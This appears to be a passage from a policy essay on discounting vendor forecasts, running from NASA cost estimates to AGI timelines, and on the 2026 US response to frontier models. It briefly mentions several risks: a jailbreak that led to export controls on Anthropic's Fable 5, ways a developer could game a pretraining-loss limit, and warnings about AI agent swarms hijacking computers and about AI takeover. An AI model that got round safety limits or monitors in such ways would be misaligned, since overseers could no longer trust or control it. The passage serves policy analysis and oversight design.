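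The rule does not seem to have made the teams better at estimating. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had gone through the analysis with 25 that had not. Development costs grew by 28.0% with the analysis and 27.5% without it, and schedules grew by 29.1% and 27.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But NASA's promises to Congress did become more reliable. They include reserves on top of the team's estimate, and headquarters controls some of that money. For 15 recent missions, Prince found that costs grew by an average of 26.0% from the teams' estimates and 11.6% from the agency's commitments. One Mars rover, which cost more than twice its estimate, accounts for much of the growth from the commitments. Without it and one other late addition to the data, that growth was 4.5%. An agency can therefore improve its plans without better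 forecasts if it measures the usual error and sets money aside to cover it.

A 70% confidence level doesn't show how bad the other 30% of outcomes will be. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that most major projects to complete development since 2009 had avoided significant overruns, but three out of 53 produced almost half of the total overrun. The Orion crew capsule accounted for almost 75% of the nearly $4.7 billion in overruns among projects NASA was developing in 2026, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026).

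### Technology readiness levels

NASA also invented the *technology readiness level*, a scale from 1 to 9 for how developed a technology is. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in conditions like those it will be used in. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real operation.

The scale is useful because it rates a technology by what has already happened instead of by the vendor's opinion. The hyperloop companies could not have shown that they had reached level 6, since no capsule had run at near full speed. GAO reports that NASA teams are supposed to finish developing new technology before the agency sets a project's official cost and schedule. NASA's record supports that order. The National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected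 Large-Scale Projects* reproduces an early GAO review in which 10 of 13 projects under way had significant cost or schedule growth. Many of the projects had struggled with new technologies or with adapting old ones.

That is weaker evidence than Park's, because it doesn't show that projects became more predictable once managers used the scale. Readiness levels also describe a technology's present state and give no dates. Prototype self-driving cars were already on public roads in 2016, but most of the companies still missed their dates by years. The levels are most useful in the second step of the procedure, where they help an agency compare a laboratory prototype with other laboratory prototypes. EPA did something similar when it separated new biofuel plants from proven ones.

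### Falcon 9: when the agency's model was wrong

All of these corrections assume that the vendor is too optimistic. But SpaceX's figures for its Falcon 9 rocket were sound, and the agency's model was wrong.

In late 2010 and early 2011, NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket should have cost to develop. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives an estimate of $3.977 billion for a project run in NASA's usual way and $1.695 billion for a more commercial approach. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on its smaller Falcon 1, which had contributed to the design, and NASA verified these figures. The two estimates were about ten times and four times the combined cost of $390 million.

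The model was a kind of outside view, since it worked from the costs of past spacecraft. But its database contained no commercial projects, only ones in which the government supervised contractors closely and paid their costs plus a fee. SpaceX did most of the work itself with a small staff. It estimated that a dollar spent on subcontractors would have bought only 20 to 33 cents' worth of work, because of their overheads and profits.

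After visiting the company, NASA's analysts corrected several inputs and reran the model for a fixed-price contract with little oversight. The new estimate was $443 million. The analysts already had SpaceX's actual costs to compare it with, so the result is weak evidence that the model can forecast accurately. With the same corrected inputs, the estimate for a conventional contract was $1.383 billion. About half of the difference came from leaving the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency out of the fixed-price estimate.

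No public decision depended on the estimate, because the rocket had already flown. If NASA had relied on such a figure beforehand, it might have rejected a cheap rocket as impossible. If SpaceX had forecast its true cost of $390 million and an official had applied the British Treasury's 200% uplift, the result would have been $1.17 billion. That is three times the true cost, but still closer to it than either of the original estimates. When the agency's reference class is a poor match, a vendor's figure can be more accurate even after a large adjustment.

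### Disputed classes, small samples and adaptable vendors

The choice of reference class often affects the result more than the arithmetic that follows. A planner who treats hyperloop as a railway will add 40% or 57% to its estimated cost, following the Department for Transport's uplifts, while one who treats it as an untested form of transport will ask how many such systems have opened. Both choices are defensible. Flyvbjerg admits that a class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and says the method helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use proven equipment.

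An agency can deal with some disputes over which reference class to use by running the calculation with two or three of them. If the decision comes out the same each time, the choice of class doesn't matter. If it changes, officials should see the whole range of results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

Small reference classes also produce imprecise estimates. In the planning example, 2 of 20 claims came true on time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 30% for the true rate. For the 60% that came true eventually, the interval is 39% to 78%. These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If half of the systems failed because of the same change in the law, the city has fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the intervals should be wider.

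Vendors can also learn the discount and exaggerate to offset it, a worry that Park cites. A Texas developer that wants planners to count 100 megawatts, and knows that the grid operator halves every request, can ask for 200. If the state requires security of $50,000 for each megawatt, the exaggeration ties up an extra $5 million, which may or may not deter the developer. The agency should therefore recalculate its discount regularly and keep a separate record for each vendor with enough history, so that a company that exaggerates now has its next forecast discounted more. This won't work on a start-up that has no record and may not survive long enough to make another forecast.

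Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree about whether the method works against deliberate distortion. Flyvbjerg thinks it has little potential when forecasters want an inaccurate forecast, because they will not use it honestly. Kahneman told Park that it works against any kind of bias if an independent body does the checking. For vendor forecasts, the two views are fairly compatible. A vendor's motives can't change the outcomes of 20 past claims, so the method works if the agency wants to know the truth. It is unlikely to work in a city that has already promised voters the new system.

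Flyvbjerg also warns that contractors who see a generous reserve may use it up. *The Green Book* says departments should typically not give the reserve to the project team. Its stated reason is that the government insures itself, but the rule also keeps contractors from seeing the money.

### What changes for AGI

AGI has never arrived before, so an agency has to judge a forecast of it by the record of other forecasts, and the choice of record makes a large difference. In a list of seven self-driving promises, none came true on time. In a list of AI companies' own forecasts, two of the six that could be judged did. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that zero successes don't imply that success is impossible. With that correction, the estimated chance that AGI arrives on time is 1 in 9, or 11%, using the first list, and 3 in 8, or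 38%, using the second.

Neither figure is a good estimate for AGI. Both lists consist of well-known claims, and the AI forecasts mostly covered narrower abilities, often only about a year ahead, so 38% is probably too high a starting point for a claim about nearly all intellectual work. But the gap between the two figures shows that much of the disagreement over AGI dates is about which past cases are relevant.

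The formula still works when the inputs come from judgement. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives 0.8 for 1 − *q* and 0.25 for *F*(2039), which multiply to a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An official who thinks the panel expects AGI too late can change either number and recalculate.

Agreement among companies is weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier example, one vendor's claim raised the prior probability from 20% to 27%. Three independent claims of the same strength would raise it to 46%. But the heads of AI companies read the same research, compete for the same investors and hear each other's predictions. If two of them are mostly repeating the third, the probability should stay close to 27%.

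Outsiders' models need a discount too. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025. Like NASA's analysts, they had a sensible method but no past example of what they had to predict. An agency that automatically adds several years to every AI forecast will make the same mistake whenever progress departs from past trends.

With such a weak reference class, the agency has to rely more on the fifth step and on interim goals due before the forecast AGI date. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that a company's AGI date is right. It expects the company to reach an interim goal 80% of the time if the date is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. Reaching the goal raises the chance to 33%, and missing it lowers the chance to 8%. If the company judges its own success and would announce it 70% of the time even when the date is wrong, an announcement raises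 the chance only to 22%.

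## Commitments that survive a wrong date, and what they mean for AGI policy

A corrected forecast can still be wrong. The city that gave its vendor's software a 50% chance of arriving within seven years must also be ready for it to arrive later or not at all. An agency can limit its losses in either case by changing what it commits to and when.

### Commitments that rely less on the forecast

The most familiar method is to commit in stages, so that officials see a small part work before they pay for the rest. The Jacksonville Transportation Authority built the cheapest phase of its driverless shuttle system first, and had not spent most of its $247 million in petrol tax when few people rode the shuttles. But a first stage also creates reasons to continue, such as the vehicle factory promised in Jacksonville.

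An agency can also pay only on delivery. In July 2020 the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for $1.95 billion, with payment due only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. This works only with vendors that can finance the work themselves, and it protects the agency's budget better than it protects its plan. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have kept its money but had no vaccine. Deposits, like those Texas requires from data-centre developers, also make the vendor share the risk, though the richest companies can easily afford them.

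Review dates oblige officials to reconsider a decision on a fixed day. Texas's utility regulator let the grid operator, ERCOT, discount data-centre requests for one year only, so the regulator had to revisit the issue in 2026, when the queue was far longer. However, agencies can postpone reviews when they are busiest, which is often when they most need them. ERCOT skipped its 2026 regional transmission plan because its planners were busy sorting the data-centre requests.

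A trigger takes effect when a specified event occurs rather than on a set date. In AI, companies have written most of the triggers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers specify in advance which capabilities they will test for and how the results will affect decisions to develop or release a model. Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress, because nobody has to act until a model crosses a specified threshold. These commitments depend on accurate tests.

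Those tests are getting harder to write. A company can argue that a model is safe by showing that it fails a test any dangerous model would pass. Once models pass all the available tests, their scores no longer show how dangerous they could be. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring models on unsolved problems instead. That would keep the tests from being too easy, but a government can't easily set a threshold on a problem whose difficulty nobody knows.

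### When preparing is worth the cost

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on an uncertain warning. A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 on heaters to save a $10,000 crop should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. In general, if preparing costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *A*, the expected saving is *p* × *A*, where *p* is the probability of the event. Preparing is worthwhile when

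*p* > *C*/*A*.

This *cost-loss rule* is a special case of the break-even formula used earlier to sort measures in Brussels and Washington. It applies when the preparation has no other use.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a government could spend $200 million on testing models and planning for such an attack, and that this would prevent a tenth of a $200 billion loss. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of the attack were above 1% ($0.2 billion divided by $20 billion). An official who gave Amodei only a one-in-fifty chance of being right should still fund the preparation.

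But the damage estimate also comes from a vendor. If the attack would cause only $20 billion in damage, the preparation would save $2 billion and the threshold would rise to 10%, so the same official should refuse. An agency therefore has to question the size of a forecast loss as well as its date. It should also count the total cost of preparing. A programme that costs $200 million a year for ten years costs $2 billion, so the attack must be correspondingly more likely over the decade to justify it.

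Suppose a labour ministry is considering an expensive measure, such as spending $30 billion to retrain people whose jobs AI may take within five years. If the retraining would prevent $50 billion in lost earnings should those jobs disappear, it is worth its cost only when the probability of the job losses is above 60%. If the new skills would be worth $6 billion even without the job losses, the threshold falls to about 55%. Few officials could be that confident, especially since Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted that he expected more entry-level job losses by May 2026 than occurred.

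Suppose one official gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 50%. If each measure's payoff depends on that arrival, both should fund a measure that is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, and neither should fund one that is worthwhile only above 55%. Their disagreement matters only for measures with thresholds between 5% and 50%. A ministry could avoid a long argument about timelines by working out the thresholds first.

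The rule leaves out the option of waiting, because it treats the choice as now or never. Officials can often wait, but only if a warning will come early enough for them to respond. Six months' notice is too short for a power station that takes four years to build. It may be enough for a government that already has a team of testers, and too short for one that still has to hire them.

### Which measures depend on the date

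The table sorts common proposals by what the public would have if powerful AI arrived ten years later than forecast.

| Measure | Result if AI is ten years late | Dependence on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations built for AI | Spare capacity that other customers may have to pay for | High |
| Subsidies for AI chips and computing centres | Equipment that is obsolete before the expected demand arrives | High |
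| Retraining for jobs AI is expected to take | Workers who have left jobs that still exist | High |
| Lower safety or environmental standards, to win a race | The harm without the expected gain | High |
| Government testing of models | Staff who can find faults in current models | Low |
| Incident reporting | Records of failures that are already happening | Low |
| Basic security at AI companies | Protection for models that are already valuable | Low |

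Many data centres need electricity whether or not AGI is near. Officials can justify a power station for them with signed contracts and measured demand, so they don't need an AGI date. If they think a much larger surge is possible, they can prepare sites and permits first. In the earlier invented example, building 50 gigawatts brought a net benefit of $60 billion if AI came on time, and the break-even probability was 40%. Spending $2 billion on sites and permits, then building only if AI was clearly arriving, would lower the break-even probability to 3%, or to 7% if waiting for that evidence halved the benefit.

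Loosening regulation is harder to reverse than it looks, because a government can restore a rule more easily than it can restore a wetland or move a data centre that a company has already built. By contrast, hiring more staff to process permits speeds up good projects without lowering the standard they must meet, and it would also help projects unrelated to AI.

The measures at the bottom of the table depend on the date more than they appear to. Tests written for today's models may be useless in ten years, although the people who wrote them would still know how to write new ones. Basic security is already worthwhile, but protection against the best-funded foreign spies could slow research considerably, and a company would accept that delay only if it expected its models to become far more dangerous. Testing can also create a political risk. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think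 tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of whichever administration inherits it. This is a good argument against giving one office unlimited power to block a release, but a weaker one against testing, and the institute itself speaks favourably of voluntary government evaluations.

People who expect AGI soon could also object that the cheap measures are far too small to prepare for it. If they are right about the date, some expensive measures also pass the cost-loss test. The table shows which of those measures need strong evidence about timing before a government commits to them, but it doesn't rule them out.

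### Planning for arrival within a few years

Amodei makes the fullest case for urgency among the company leaders. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. He opposes stopping altogether but wants companies to slow down, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

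Others outside the companies' management are as worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover in the next few years was high. An official could take that to mean 10% or 50%. Whether a government should restrict AI development at great expense would depend on which figure was right, but either would justify a measure worth taking at a 1% risk.

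On this view, an agency should now put independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Governments should also negotiate with China and make it legal for competing companies to agree on limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement* (AI building ever better AI), and pacing in general. The first three would be useful with today's models. The case for speed limits depends much more on the date, because slowing research that is not yet dangerous delays cures and other benefits for little gain. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures.

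Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei gives Karpf some support by promising in his own essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A leading company has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that freezes everyone's position. This is a reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but a regulator could still adopt evaluators and audits without accepting Anthropic's forecast or its preferred speed.

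### Treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI could matter as much as electricity, but that its effects will take decades because new methods have to be turned into useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. They change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

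"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, instead of trying to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. An agency following this advice would now require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, fund research on how people use AI, and strengthen defences that help against any attacker, without planning its budget around the date of AGI.

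Electronic health records and the small effect of AI on employment so far both fit this view. Hacking fits less well, because attackers can use a new model without first reorganising an institution or retraining its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders get the same tools. Anthropic relied on that idea in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Their answer holds only while defenders can repair software faster than attackers can break into it.

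### Scenario planning

Government foresight offices usually avoid choosing a date. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), Britain's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030, ranging from highly capable and unpredictable AI to AI that disappoints. State transport departments have used the same technique for self-driving vehicles. The National Academies cite exercises in New York and Michigan that explored a range of possible effects on travel.

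An agency using this approach would test each measure in every scenario, keep those that do tolerably well in all of them, and choose indicators of which scenario is unfolding. This protects well against a single wrong forecast. But scenarios normally come without probabilities, so officials can't use them to decide whether to spend $200 million or $30 billion. For that, they could calculate each measure's cost-loss threshold and ask whether anyone's honest probability estimate falls below it.

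An agency could start on incident reporting and better testing without choosing between these approaches. It would have to choose before limiting how fast companies develop AI, or deciding that no limit was needed.

### The American response in 2026

The United States has mostly waited for dangerous capabilities to appear before acting. One appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. Companies had been submitting models for voluntary government tests since 2024, but the government had not published a threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release.

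| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | 0 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early government access to models | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public | 63 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
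| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 80 |
| 1 July | Access to Anthropic's two models begins to return | 85 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the tests and threshold required by the June order | 116 |

The order asked but did not require developers to give the government access to new models before anyone else. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow up to 30 days for this in their release schedules. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that three agencies had 60 days to build classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models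 the arrangement would cover.

Ten days later the Commerce Department acted without them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, so the company cut off every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way round the model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

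Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, so its account needs independent support, which the government's silence makes hard to get. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that the company added a new filter to block such attempts before restoring access. It may have done so because the flaw was serious, or because adding a filter was the quickest way to get the controls lifted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the return began on 1 July, so customers had gone without the models for nearly three weeks.

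The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that a compulsory permit system would need an existing legal power or a new law, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither. Export controls gave the government a power it could use immediately. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI then had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI got approval for a wide release on 8 July. The Center, a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

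### How much warning the trigger gave

A model of the same class reached the public 63 days after the April announcement. The government took 56 days to issue an order and allowed another 60 for the tests, so even on its own timetable it would have been ready 53 days too late. It had advance warning only because Anthropic chose to hold back the first model, Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it on 7 April.

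Thirty days of early access wouldn't have solved this. According to Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours. The US government still withdrew the model three days after its release. Officials had access but apparently hadn't agreed in advance which result should stop a launch and who would decide.

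Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the lack of preparation. "There's been no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", he told Politico, as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS. Khan served the other party, but the dates support his criticism. Hiring testers, finding the legal authority and writing a threshold all take months, cost little and don't require a forecast of when the first dangerous model will appear, so a government could have done all three in 2024.

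Waiting is still defensible. The government avoided spending heavily on the wrong threat, responded within ten weeks, and restored the models when it was satisfied. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic", but a three-week ban costs much less than an unneeded power station. Waiting would be far riskier if the first sign of a danger were an attack rather than a company's announcement.

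Agencies may also get less warning next time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At 1.9 times the speed, models would make twelve months' worth of earlier progress in about six. An agency that set a trigger in 2023 to allow a year for preparation would have needed to reset it by 2026.

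In September, the government added promises from the companies when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and describes it as industry self-regulation. The framework required by the June order was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms. It is reasonable to keep the test questions classified, since developers could train models to pass them, but the government could still publish the threshold, the deadline for a decision and the way to appeal.

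### Who does the measuring

A trigger is only as trustworthy as whoever measures it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a more capable model.

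In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what models learn in the second stage of training, including how to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its finished products became much more capable.

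Companies' loss figures also aren't directly comparable. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If the first company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit set there would stop only the second company. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem.

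Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within a limit on pre-training loss. They still think such a limit would be better than none, as one part of a wider set of controls.

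In each of these proposals, the company would supply the figure that determines whether it must slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more figures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Publishing the figures is useful because a company that reports every quarter will find it harder to change the definition later, but Anthropic still chose what to measure.

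Outside evaluators improve on this only if they can publish what they find. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk and had negotiated the right to disclose the cuts.

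METR already runs the same tests on different companies' models and compares the results over time. A government institute can do this and also use classified knowledge of real attacks. If a law gave it the power, it could demand access to the models, which the British and American institutes currently get by agreement.

Government testers have their own conflicts of interest. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry and imposed the controls on Fable 5. If the center had published how its test results compared with a threshold set before the launch, outsiders could have judged whether the department was following the evidence.
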